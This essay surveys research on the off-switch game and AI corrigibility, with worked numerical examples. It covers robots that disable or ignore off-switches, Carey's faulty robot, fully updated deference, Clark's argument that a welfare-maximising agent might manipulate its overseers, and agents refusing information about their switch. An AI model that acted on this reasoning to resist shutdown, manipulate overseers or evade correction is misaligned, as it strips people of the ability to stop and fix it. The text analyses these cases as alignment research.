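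Suppose Rob is certain that the hotel is worth 40 to Alice, but there is a 5% chance that she rejects it by mistake. Deferring is then worth 38 and booking is worth 40, so Rob books. If Rob is right about the hotel, Alice would want this too.

Most designs in artificial intelligence effectively make the agent certain in this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent in a standard decision problem can replace its uncertainty about rewards with an average and behave exactly as before. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, explains that this is valid only if the agent can't get more evidence about the true objective. If Rob replaced its range of −40 to 60 with the average, 10, it would still book the same hotel whenever it couldn't ask. But when it could ask, it would see no point in doing so, and it would lose the 8 it could have gained.

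### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes make mistakes when using an off-switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off-switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler would struggle to understand a fault in its driving, let alone respond to it properly.

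To study cases between the toddler and the perfectly rational human, they let the human approve a plan with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how error-prone she is. As β approaches zero she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows her decisions approach the toss of a coin. Her mistakes are mostly about plans that don't matter much. With β = 10, she wrongly rejects a plan worth 5 about 38% of the time, but a plan worth 50 less than 1% of the time.

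They also assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Integration by parts gives a useful identity for such a distribution. For a smooth function f with slope f′,

E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)].

With π in place of f, the left side is the value of deferring. The robot's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ, if μ is positive, and otherwise to stop, which is worth 0. Subtracting this gives

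Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]) if μ ≥ 0, and

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|E[π(U)] if μ < 0.

In the first case, 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that the human presses the switch when the robot would have acted. In the second, E[π(U)] is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead when it would have stopped. Either way, it is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The paper calls this event a correction, C, and so reaches the formula in its Theorem 2:

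Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

The term |μ| Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. It is large when the robot expects its plan to be very good or very bad and the human often disagrees.

The other term, σ²E[π′(U)], is what the robot expects to gain because the human's decisions to overrule it aren't random. The variance σ² measures how much the robot has left to learn. The average slope E[π′(U)] measures how much more likely she is to approve a plan if it is a little better for her. Their product is the covariance between her approval and U, which was 12 in the hotel example. The loss from random overruling there was 10 × 0.4 = 4, so the incentive is again 12 − 4 = 8.

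The robot should defer if the gain exceeds the loss. If μ is zero, the robot has no preference about whether to act that she could overrule, so it should defer to anyone whose decisions are even slightly better than random. If the average slope is negative, she tends to approve the plans that are worse for her, so the robot should never defer.

For the error-prone human above, the average slope equals E[π(U)(1 − π(U))] / β. The product π(1 − π) is largest when she is equally likely to press or not, and close to zero when she is almost certain to do one or the other, so the robot gains little by consulting someone whose answer it can predict. It also gains little if β is large, because her answer then barely depends on the plan.

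Theorem 2 holds for other smooth patterns of error too, and one of them is easier to calculate by hand. Suppose the human estimates what the plan is worth to her, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 40, and approves the plan if her estimate is positive. The robot's belief has a standard deviation of 30. The table compares her with a human who never errs:

| Robot's mean estimate μ | Human | Gain from her judgement | Loss from random overruling | Δ |
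|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | never errs | 11.3 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| 10 | errs | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 40 | never errs | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 40 | errs | 5.2 | 8.5 | −3.3 |

A robot with a mild opinion of its plan defers both to a human who never errs and to one who sometimes does, while a robot with a strong opinion defers only to the first. The confident robot expects the second human to switch it off 21% of the time, but it sees only a 9% chance that its plan is bad, so it expects more than half of her presses to be mistakes. It therefore acts without asking her. This is the right choice if its belief is accurate, but nobody outside the robot can tell from this behaviour whether it is.

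### Five numbers instead of a bell curve

The bell curve and the formula for π(U) are convenient, but there is no particular reason to expect them in practice. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop both in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, where the robot may have any belief about U and the human's error rate may differ between good and bad plans.

One approach is to model the error-prone human as a rational player, so that standard game theory applies. The human has only two options, so any mistake means choosing the worse one. A human who is right 90% of the time therefore behaves like a rational player who has a 90% chance of wanting what is good for her and a 10% chance of wanting the opposite. Before the robot moves, chance determines which of these she wants and whether the robot's plan is good or bad, so the robot could be in any of four games. In two of them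 the players want the same thing, and in the other two their interests are directly opposed. The robot doesn't know which game it is playing.

The robot's best choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, the average value of a good plan, the average value of a bad one, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. Take the hotel worth between −40 and 60 again, and suppose that Alice wrongly rejects a tenth of the good hotels and wrongly accepts a fifth of the bad ones. Booking without asking is still worth 10. Deferring is worth

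0.6 × 0.9 × 30 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 14.6.

Rob does better by deferring because Alice prevents more harm than she causes. She avoids an average loss of 0.4 × 0.8 × 20 = 6.4 by stopping bad bookings and gives up an average gain of 0.6 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.8 by turning down good ones. The difference is the 4.6 that Rob gains by asking. If Alice turned down good hotels often enough, Rob would do better to book without asking. If she let through enough bad bookings, he would do better to stop than to defer.

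Wängberg and colleagues overstate the result when they claim that this covers any human whose errors depend on U. Their formula multiplies the average value of a good plan by the probability that the human approves a good plan. This is correct only if the human is equally likely to misjudge every good plan, and equally likely to misjudge every bad one. Suppose good hotels are worth either 1 or 99, equally often, and Alice accepts all those worth 99 but rejects half of those worth 1. She approves 75% of the good hotels, and they are worth 50 on average, so the formula gives deferring a value of 37.5 when the hotel is good. The true value is 49.75, because the good hotels she rejects are all worth 1.

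The error-prone human in the original paper makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, so a robot that relies on five numbers could be too reluctant to consult her. Whatever the robot believes, the formula for Δ still implies that deferring beats acting if the expected harm from the bad plans she would stop exceeds the expected benefit of the good plans she would reject.

Wängberg and colleagues add a way to see what the robot is weighing up without assuming a bell curve. The robot may process data faster than the human (they mention trading shares within milliseconds), while the human knows more about what she wants. They also note that the game fits any situation where an agent can hand a decision to a human, even without a switch.

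### How uncertain should designers make the robot?

Since uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to defer, designers might want to make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea with a model of a designer who builds a robot for a customer she hasn't met. The designer knows from market research how much customers differ. Each customer roughly indicates to the robot how much she values its plan, and the designer can keep the robot uncertain by making it believe that these indications are less reliable than they are.

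In their calculations, the robot's incentive to defer rose steadily with its uncertainty, but its value to customers peaked when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. They conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

A robot can lose value by deferring to someone who is more likely to be wrong. In the last row of the table for the error-prone human, the robot expected its plan to be worth 40, with a standard deviation of 30, and it did better by acting than by deferring. Suppose its designers double the standard deviation to 60. The robot now calculates that it gains 5.5 by deferring, so it defers. If 30 was the correct figure, its customers lose 3.3 on average. That is a modest loss in exchange for a robot that people can stop, and designers who doubted their own figure of 30 might gladly accept it.

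The loss can be much larger when the robot has many plans to choose from, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that value then fell more steeply as the incentive to defer increased. The off-switch lets a human reject a plan, but it doesn't help the robot find a better one. Suppose there are ten hotels, one worth 50 to Alice and nine worth −20 each, and Rob can propose only one. A Rob that takes her hints seriously picks the right hotel 80% of the time. On average, it is worth 40 to her if it defers and she answers truthfully, and 36 if it books without asking. A Rob designed to treat her hints as noise picks at random, and is worth 5 to her on average if it defers and nothing if it stops. This second Rob has a stronger incentive to defer, 5 against 4, but is worth only an eighth as much to Alice.

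## Does valuing what a press reveals mean obeying it?

If Alice's answers may mislead Rob, hearing an answer can differ in value from being bound by it. Neth shows that Rob may then be willing to listen to Alice but not to let her switch it off.

### Listening and deferring

Neth returns to the Rob who puts U between −10 and 90, for whom booking the hotel is worth 40 and deferring to a faultless Alice is worth 40.5. Suppose that her answer now misleads Rob with probability e, whether or not she would like the hotel. A noisy line may turn her "yes" into a "no", or she may lie, or deceive herself about what she wants. There is a 90% chance that she would like the hotel, which is then worth 45 to her on average, and a 10% chance that she would dislike it, when it is worth −5. Deferring is therefore worth

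0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e.

This falls below 40 when e is more than 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. Above that error rate, Rob books without asking.

Now let Rob hear Alice's answer and still choose for itself. If she approves, it books. If she rejects the hotel, Rob compares what it would gain by booking when she has rejected a good hotel with what it would lose when she has rejected a bad one. The balance is

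0.9 × e × 45 − 0.1 × (1 − e) × 5 = 41e − 0.5.

This is negative when the error rate is below 1.2%, so Rob stops, and positive above 1.2%, so Rob books anyway. Alice's answer therefore stops affecting Rob's choice, and becomes worthless, at exactly the error rate where Rob stops deferring. In Neth's example of e = 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while listening is worth exactly 40 because Rob books whatever Alice says.

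At 2%, Rob overrules her rejection even though, after seeing it, Rob is 84% sure that she would dislike the hotel. It books because she would lose only 5 on average if she disliked the hotel, and would gain 45 if she liked it.

The two thresholds coincide whenever the robot can only go ahead or stop. The human's answer then has value only if it would change what the robot does, which means going ahead after a "yes" and stopping after a "no", as a robot that defers would. (The exception is a human who is wrong so often that the robot should do the opposite of what she says.) So in this setting, a robot that would give something up to hear the answer would also let a press take effect.

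The trouble is how easily the value disappears. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, there is a Rob confident enough not to defer. The same calculation for the four ranges in the earlier table gives:

| Range of U | Error rate above which Rob books or stops without asking |
|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 50% |
| −40 to 60 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 0.01% |

These figures depend on which mistakes Alice makes as well as how many. Neth's Alice is as likely to misjudge a hotel worth 90 to her as one worth 1. If she erred like the error-prone human in the off-switch game, with β = 6.5, she would misjudge about one hotel in thirteen, mostly ones that mattered little to her, and the Rob with the range −10 to 90 would still defer, but by a small margin.

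When Rob no longer wants to defer, what it does about the switch depends on how the switch is wired. If a press cuts the power, Rob has to get around the switch before Alice can use it, and at e = 2% it gains 0.32 on average by doing so. If a press only lights a lamp, Rob can leave the switch alone and ignore the lamp. Neth calls an incentive to listen without an incentive to comply "cold comfort".

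### A press can tell the robot to do something else

A robot with a third option can value a press highly and never obey it. Suppose Rob can book a hotel by the sea or one in the city, and believes that Alice would like exactly one of them, with equal odds for each. The right one is worth 30 to her and the wrong one −20, so booking either without asking is worth 5 on average. If Rob proposes the seaside hotel and defers, it gets 30 half the time and 0 otherwise, so deferring is worth 15. If it can hear her answer and then choose, it gets 30 every time, because when she presses the switch, Rob learns that she would prefer the city hotel and books that instead of switching off.

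This Rob would rather defer than book without seeing the signal. But it would most like to see whether Alice presses the switch while removing the switch's power to stop it, and it would give up as much as 15 for this. If Alice then pressed the switch because she had decided not to travel, she would still be booked into the city. Rob's beliefs didn't include that possibility, so it could not have learned it from the press.

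Soares and colleagues gave an early version of this objection in 2015, before the off-switch game existed. They imagine an agent that maximises the internal satisfaction of all humans and is uncertain what satisfies them. Its programmers expect that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it might well take an interest in their complaints. But it would still resist being turned off by people who wanted it to stop drugging everyone. Its uncertainty about the facts lets people correct its estimates but not the rule by which it turns evidence into a goal, which is the source of the problem in this example.

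### Learning by other means

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note an important limitation of their model: the robot can learn about its objective only from the human's use of the switch. If the robot had another source of information, they write, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide whether to act.

Suppose the Rob who puts U between −40 and 60 faces an Alice who gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Booking is worth 10 and deferring is worth 16.7, so Rob defers. Then it finds that it can read Alice's travel diaries, which would show exactly what the hotel is worth to her. Reading them and deciding for itself is worth 18. Rob now gains 1.3 by making sure that she can't stop it by mistake, even though her answer was worth 6.7 to it before it found the diaries.

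The diaries don't have to be perfect to replace Alice's answer. If they led Rob to the right decision 99% of the time, and their errors were independent of Alice's, he would follow the diaries whenever they and Alice pointed to different decisions. Her answer would then be worth nothing to him, because he valued the press only as evidence and the diaries are better evidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general form of this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers to people because they know something it doesn't would do even better to learn what they know, for instance by watching them. Once it has learned everything it can, it has "fully updated" and has no further reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a reply from MIRI to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. It gives the example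 of an AI whose designers are delighted that it is trying to satisfy human preferences instead of its own, until it announces that it will tile the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Because the AI is unsure what that colour is, it has a reason to ask people about it, but not about whether they want the paperclips.

How much this matters depends on what the agent ends up believing. If it has correctly learned what Alice wants, then a press that contradicts it is a mistake by her own standards, and she loses nothing when it carries on. If it has settled on something false, more evidence may only make it surer, and it gives no weight to the press that was meant to catch the error. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a problem for designers who can't be confident that their agent would reach the right answer given enough evidence, and they are also the ones who most need an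 off-switch. The agent's uncertainty may still help them for a while, because an agent that hasn't finished learning will let them stop it, which gives them time to look for what they got wrong.

### Robots with the wrong idea of people

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how deference changes as a robot learns. In the paper's model, a human gives an order at every step and the robot chooses whether to follow it. The human knows what she values but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot tries to infer her values from her past orders, and its obedience is the probability that it follows the next one.

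Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that follows every order, and that it follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational. In their simulations, where the human chose among ten actions, the robot's obedience fell as it learned from her, until it followed her only when she gave the best order available. The less rational she was, the longer the robot took to learn from her, but the more it eventually gained by disobeying. This decline in obedience looks much like fully updated deference, but they count it as a benefit because the robot gets more for the human than she could have got by giving orders.

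The robot's disobedience benefits the person only if its model of her is right. Milli and colleagues show that a robot of this kind never follows an order unless at least one of its hypotheses about her values would make the ordered action best. Imagine a car that assumes its passenger either likes or dislikes speed, but is unsure how much. It can go slowly, at a medium speed or fast. If she likes speed, fast is best, and if she dislikes it, slow is best. Medium is not best under any of the car's hypotheses, so when she orders medium, the car picks one of the other speeds. A robot would likewise ignore an order to stop if every hypothesis it considered made some other action preferable.

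A robot whose model of the human's values leaves out something the human cares about is less obedient than it should be, and may do worse than a robot that always obeys. If its model contains irrelevant extra features, it is more obedient, and it still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest giving robots models that are too complex rather than too simple. They also found that a robot using one simple method of estimating a person's values should obey that person's first order nearly every time, so if it would often disobey first orders, it has reason to suspect that its model is missing something. In the long run they want robots to decide for themselves when to obey, but until the models are better, they want robots to err on the side of obedience.

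*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a case where the fault is in the robot's code. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. Carey's robot can do a safe job worth 1 or a risky job worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is a fact about the human that only the human knows. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky job is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a coding error that replaces the minus sign with a plus, so it calculates that the risky job is worth either 2 or 54.

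In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the robot does the risky job and loses 50, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. No outcome is better than 2, so the human expects a loss whatever orders she gives.

Adding an off-switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. According to the faulty formula, going ahead is better than stopping for either value of θ, so a rational human would never order a stop. Carey's robots assume that people occasionally choose at random, and the robot with the faulty formula can explain an order to stop only as one of those random choices. It therefore learns nothing about θ from the press. By its own calculation, this robot is following the theory of the off-switch game exactly, and it cannot find the fault by reasoning about the human.

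Carey then tries several repairs, and asks each time whether the human has any way of giving orders that yields a gain on average:

| Design | Can the human expect a gain? |
|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the switch | No |
| The programmers force it to obey | Yes, 0.9 |
| They force it to obey, but it can avoid the situation in which the switch works | No |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | No, because sound robots shut down too |
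| As above, with a reward equal to what it expects from carrying on | Only if avoiding the switch costs it something |

In the second design, the human orders the safe job and then orders a shutdown if the robot starts the risky one. Sound robots do the safe job and earn 1, and faulty ones stop and earn 0. In the third design, the faulty robot knows that it would have to obey, so it keeps away from the switch. The later repairs have the same problem of matching rewards that the depot's engineers had.

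The theorems of the off-switch game assume that the robot's beliefs are correct, so they don't cover these cases. Carey argues that this assumption is out of place because people want a shutdown button for when their other safeguards have failed, including the reasoning that was supposed to make the robot willing to stop. Carey would prefer obedience to depend on something much smaller, such as a single module that engineers have checked. The table suggests that such a module would be necessary but not enough, since a robot that can avoid its switch must also have no reason to do so.

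### Should the robot have deferred at all?

One reply to Neth is that Rob is behaving well. If its beliefs are sound and Alice makes mistakes, a Rob that always deferred would often serve her badly. Neth accepts this for a Rob whose prior (the probabilities it starts with before hearing from Alice) is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers the hard task of writing down what people want, and writing down a good prior over what people want is presumably just as hard. If Alice's answers can mislead, whether Rob lets her stop it depends on that prior, so the designers still face their original problem.

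Neth also doesn't think designers could solve this by making Rob certain that people never send misleading signals. People do mislead each other, and an AI needs an accurate picture of them to do many useful things, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. Even if failures to defer were rare, Neth argues, a single one could do irreversible harm. In an example from Russell, a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough that people would accept this, and doubtful enough about the reliability of their answers, it carries out the plan without asking.

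Thorstad is more optimistic about such cases. He considers only agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and requests that people make before the agent decides whether to interfere with its button. He treats such a request as a warning, which carries more weight if people can express how worried they are. Because a catastrophe would be so bad, many agents would then prefer to stop.

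In an invented example, a robot thinks there is a 99.9% chance that its climate plan will be worth 10 and a 0.1% chance that it will be a catastrophe worth −5,000. The plan is worth about 5 on average, so the robot would go ahead. Then people ask it to stop. The robot thinks they would do this 90% of the time if a catastrophe were coming and 5% of the time otherwise. The request therefore raises its probability of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.8%. The plan is now worth about −79 on average, so the robot stops, even though it is 98% sure that the request is a false alarm.

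Rob did the reverse and overruled Alice despite being 84% sure that she was right. The robots acted differently because Rob believed that the hotel could do Alice only a little harm and might do her a lot of good, whereas the climate robot gave some weight to a disaster hundreds of times larger than the benefit. Thorstad's argument therefore needs three premises: the agent already gives some probability to catastrophe, regards it as bad by its own standards, and thinks that people are more likely to object when one is coming. With these numbers, the request stops the climate robot only if its initial probability of catastrophe was above about 1 in 9,000.

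Thorstad says that anyone who still expects such an agent to carry on has to assume that it is badly confused about morality and human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even after people have stated those preferences emphatically. He thinks the usual arguments don't give this assumption the defence it needs. Carey's faulty robot is at least an example of how little confusion it might take. It tries to serve the human but has one wrong sign. Its beliefs rule out a bad outcome from the risky job, so a request to stop can't make one seem more likely. On the possibility that the agent is unconcerned, *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that the off-switch result holds only for an agent already trying to maximise a human's utility, and calls building one a difficult open problem.

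Thorstad and Neth don't directly contradict each other. Thorstad claims that the arguments for expecting resistance are incomplete, and Neth says the same of the argument for guaranteed deference. Both claims seem right. A designer who wants assurance about a particular machine would still have to examine what that machine believes about rare disasters and about the people who might warn it of them.

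### When the incentive changes sign

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to identify the point where a reason to reduce human control becomes a reason to preserve it. Clark calls an agent settled if it thinks its overseers' interventions never correct anything. Such an agent sees the chance of an intervention only as an expected loss to its goal, so it would be better off if people were less likely to intervene. An agent that gives interventions some corrective value can instead have a reason to preserve human control. An intervention can have this value by informing the agent, as when Rob learns from Alice's press that she would hate the hotel, or by catching a mistake, even if the agent learns nothing.

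The second kind doesn't require doubt about the goal. Suppose the depot robot is certain its goal is right, but knows that on 2% of days it makes a serious mistake that would lose it 300. The foreman catches half of these mistakes in time, which saves it 3 a day on average. He also stops it needlessly on one day in ten, which loses it 10 each time, or 1 a day on average. The robot gains 2 a day from the foreman's having a switch, so it wants the switch to work.

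In the case of fully updated deference, an agent that has learned everything about people's preferences learns nothing more about them from a press, but it may still want someone to catch its mistakes. It has this reason only as long as it keeps making them. If the depot robot improved until it made serious mistakes on only 0.5% of days, the foreman would save it 0.75 a day but still lose it 1, so it would be better off without the switch. Clark calls this corrective value a wasting asset because it falls as the agent becomes more competent. The agent must also know that it makes mistakes. Carey's faulty robot needed correction more than most, but it did not know that anything was wrong with it.

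For informative presses, Clark takes the conditions from the off-switch literature: the agent's uncertainty about its objective must be well calibrated, the human's decisions must be a reasonably good guide to that objective, and the agent must not have a better source of the same information. Even then, Clark thinks the change of sign is more secure for shutting an agent down than for giving it a new objective. An agent that is unsure what Alice wants may let her stop it, but it would have the usual reason to resist if somebody tried to make it stop caring about what she wants.

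Clark conjectures that training will produce settled agents by default, but acknowledges that this view has serious rivals. One reason for the conjecture is that an agent is uncertain about its objective in the relevant sense only if its designers have defined the objective as an unknown it must discover. A clever agent would surely realise that people gave it its goal and might have made an error, but this belief about its designers would affect what it did only if its goal were to do what they had intended.

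A settled agent with a good goal might not be safe to leave in charge of its own switch either. Clark considers an agent that correctly aims at the total welfare of humanity. It would have no reason to harm people in general, but its overseers may intervene for reasons that have little to do with anyone's welfare, such as legal liability. The agent could manipulate them to prevent this. Clark estimates very roughly that 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people oversee advanced AI. Even if manipulation destroyed all of their welfare, the total would fall by only about 2.5 parts in a million. Clark acknowledges that the argument fails if everyone loses welfare when people lose control of the agent, or if the goal forbids manipulating even one overseer whatever the gain.

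## Can a rational agent refuse free information about its switch?

By Good's theorem, an agent can't expect to lose by looking at its switch for free, but the theorem depends on several assumptions. An agent that violates one of them may give something up to avoid learning whether anyone has pressed the switch.

### Ordinary reasons not to look

Many refusals to look are easy to explain. When the switch is rarely pressed, for example, the depot robot gains too little from seeing it to justify walking across the depot.

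A signal may also limit what its observer can do. Nelson is said to have put his telescope to his blind eye at the Battle of Copenhagen so that he wouldn't see the flags ordering him to withdraw. Suppose the engineers force the robot to stop whenever it has seen its lamp lit, and the lamp is right 80% of the time. With c = 10 and p = 0.1, a robot that watches the lamp expects 8, and one that looks away and works expects 9, so it looks away. If it were free to ignore the lamp, it would lose nothing by watching. Seeing the lamp lit removes its option to keep working, so the information isn't free in Good's sense.

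Refusal is more surprising when looking costs nothing and leaves every option open.

### Giving extra weight to the worst case

Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability alone. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility also depends on how the outcomes rank. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by w(x), where x is the probability of doing at least as well as the better outcome. If w(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility. If w(x) = x², the gains count for less than they do in expected utility, and the worst outcome counts for more.

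*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) uses w(x) = x² to show how such an agent comes to refuse information. The agent holds one of a hundred equally likely tickets and must choose between two lotteries. Its utility equals the money it wins.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe lottery | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky lottery | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

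The safe lottery is worth 1,000. The risky one gives a 99% chance of at least $1,000 and a 10% chance of $1,000 more, so it is worth

0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1.

The agent therefore chooses the safe lottery. (An ordinary maximiser would value the risky one at 1,090 and take it.)

Suppose someone offers to tell the agent, for free, whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, both lotteries pay $1,000 and the choice doesn't matter. If it is, the risky lottery pays $2,000 with probability 10/11, which the agent values at (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, so it switches to the risky lottery. The agent can foresee that accepting the offer amounts to taking the risky lottery, which it now values at 990.1, so it refuses, and it would pay up to $9.90 not to be told.

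The example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer the safe lottery here, but prefer the risky one if tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing in either lottery. This pattern violates the independence condition, which requires that preferences between two options not depend on what the options have in common. Wakker (1988) argues in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that any agent who violates this condition will avoid information in some choice.

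According to Campbell-Moore and Salow, Buchak's explanation is that evidence can mislead. An agent with ticket 1 would have won $1,000 if it had stayed ignorant, but wins nothing because it learned something true. An ordinary maximiser expects the gains from evidence to outweigh this risk, but an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may not.

A clear view of the depot's switch can't mislead the robot in this way. Even a very cautious robot would look, because it could then choose the best action whether or not the foreman had pressed. With c = 10, it wouldn't refuse to look at an unreliable lamp either, because the only payoffs are 10 and 0, and caution doesn't change which action is more likely to get 10. It might refuse if it also had a slow mode, worth 8.2 whether or not the foreman had pressed. With p = 0.1, a robot that uses w(x) = x² values working blind at 8.1, so it chooses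 the slow mode. If it saw a lamp that was right 60% of the time, it would work when the lamp was dark and go slow when it was lit. It would then get 10 in 54% of cases, 8.2 in 42% and nothing in 4%. It values that prospect at about 8.08, less than the slow mode's 8.2, so it would rather not see the lamp.

Neth applies this kind of worry to the off-switch game. People may want machines that pay special attention to the worst case, and such a machine might avoid learning what they prefer. This can't happen in the original game. When Alice is rational, deferring gives Rob the better of U and 0 whatever U turns out to be, so it is never worse than booking or stopping, however cautious Rob is. Caution could lead Rob to refuse the information only if Alice's answers might mislead it, or if it had more options to choose from after hearing them.

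Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that giving a cautious agent a separate desire for accurate beliefs wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, because an agent that pursues accuracy with the same caution can also have reason to avoid evidence.

### Information that blurs a probability

An agent with very little evidence may have no single probability for an event. Some philosophers represent its belief by a set of probabilities instead, and Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that such an agent may pay to avoid free evidence. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, give an example with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colours are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn a marble is drawn from, and the agent may bet on black, winning 3 if the marble is black and losing 1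 if it is white.

Before the agent knows which urn the coin toss selected, its probability for black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1. If it learns that the marble comes from the first urn, it doesn't know how many of that urn's marbles are black, so its probability for black widens to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the bet is now worth anything from −1 to 3. The same happens if it learns that the marble comes from the second urn.

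Suppose the agent follows gamma-maximin, a rule that picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. It bets if it isn't told which urn it faces, but declines if it is told, whichever urn that is. It therefore expects a utility of 1 if it stays ignorant and 0 if it learns the urn, so it would give up to 1 unit of utility to avoid learning.

A lamp that might be wired backwards could affect the depot robot similarly. If the robot has no idea how likely that is, seeing the lamp, whether lit or dark, widens its probability of a press from 10% to the whole range from 0 to 1. Suppose the robot follows gamma-maximin and has the slow mode available. It would work if it hadn't seen the lamp, expecting 9, but if it had, it would go slow and get 8.2. It would therefore give up as much as 0.8 to avoid seeing the lamp. An engineer could remove this motive by testing the wiring.

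Bradley and Steele think that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, because a sensible person would ignore any evidence that turned out to be unhelpful. They favour a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better under every probability in the set. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes allows it, and they cite earlier work showing that no rule for such agents can do better. Engineers therefore still couldn't be sure that a robot following the rule would look at its lamp.

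### An agent that doubts its own reasoning

Good's proof also needs the agent to be certain that it will update correctly on what it learns. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that a rational agent shouldn't be certain of this, because how it will update is an empirical question. A stroke can damage a person's reasoning, and a fault can damage a machine's. The argument needs only some probability that the agent will make a mistake, even if it never does.

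In one of Neth's examples, Ann can see the first toss of a coin before she bets on the second. She doesn't know how the coin is biased, and thinks that whichever side comes up first has a two-thirds chance of coming up again. Backing that side in a modest bet, which wins or loses 1, would then be worth 1/3. Backing it in a reckless bet, which wins 2 or loses 10, would be worth −2. Without seeing the first toss, she can do no better than 0. But she gives probability ε to making too much of the first toss and choosing the reckless bet. For her, looking is worth

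(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε,

which is negative if ε is more than 1/7. (Neth's overconfident Ann is 90% sure of the second toss. At exactly 90% she would value the two bets equally, so she has to be slightly surer than that.)

Neth proves that any doubt of this kind, however small, would make an agent refuse free information in some possible choice. Suppose a piece of evidence ought to leave an agent 40% sure of something, but the agent fears that it would become 60% sure. If it is choosing whether to take a bet that is worth taking only above 50%, looking at the evidence can only lead it into a bet that it now considers bad. The proof assumes that the agent's errors are unrelated to which action is best, and under that assumption doubt never makes information more valuable. Whether an agent would refuse to look at its switch still depends on the payoffs.

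The depot example illustrates this, with numbers that are not Neth's. Let c = 10, and suppose a camera gives the robot a clear image of the switch. The robot thinks it would misread the image and choose wrongly with probability r, whether or not the foreman had pressed. Looking is then worth 10(1 − r) to the robot and working blind is worth 10(1 − p), so it refuses to look when r exceeds p. That threshold is 10% if the foreman presses on one day in ten, and 0.1% if he presses on one day in a thousand.

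A robot that expects to go wrong 20% of the time after looking can't rely on itself to ignore what it has seen, though it could ignore an unreliable lamp. Looking is worth −1 to this robot, so it would give up as much as 1 to unplug the camera.

Looking at the switch can leave the robot worse off than not looking only if it might stop when nobody has pressed. If that were its only possible mistake, the threshold at p = 0.1 would be about 11% instead of 10%. Engineers could therefore weaken the robot's motive to look away by letting it resume quickly after a needless stop.

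Doubt is more dangerous if the robot can disable the switch before the foreman reaches it. The table assumes, as before, that p = 0.1 and that disabling the switch reduces the robot's payoff by 0.5. In the last column, pressing the switch cuts the motor's power, and the robot works unless its power is cut.

| Robot's doubt, r | Look and decide | Work without looking | Disable the switch | Let a press cut the power |
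|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 7% | 9.3 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 20% | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |

If a press only changes what the camera shows, a robot with a doubt above 5% disables the switch, even though it doesn't object to stopping. If a press cuts the power instead, the robot has nothing to interpret, so its doubt is a reason to leave the switch alone. An agent that distrusts its later judgement can therefore prefer a switch that forces it to stop over one that only gives it information. Neth compares Ann to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he listened to the Sirens.

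Neth finds the same self-doubt in everyday life. Teachers mark essays without seeing the names because they might give too much weight to a student's earlier grades. People avoid a manipulative speaker even if everything the speaker says is true. An agent that thought its operators chose their messages to manipulate it would have a similar reason not to read them, and would then miss any stop command among them.

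### When looking is a sign of a press

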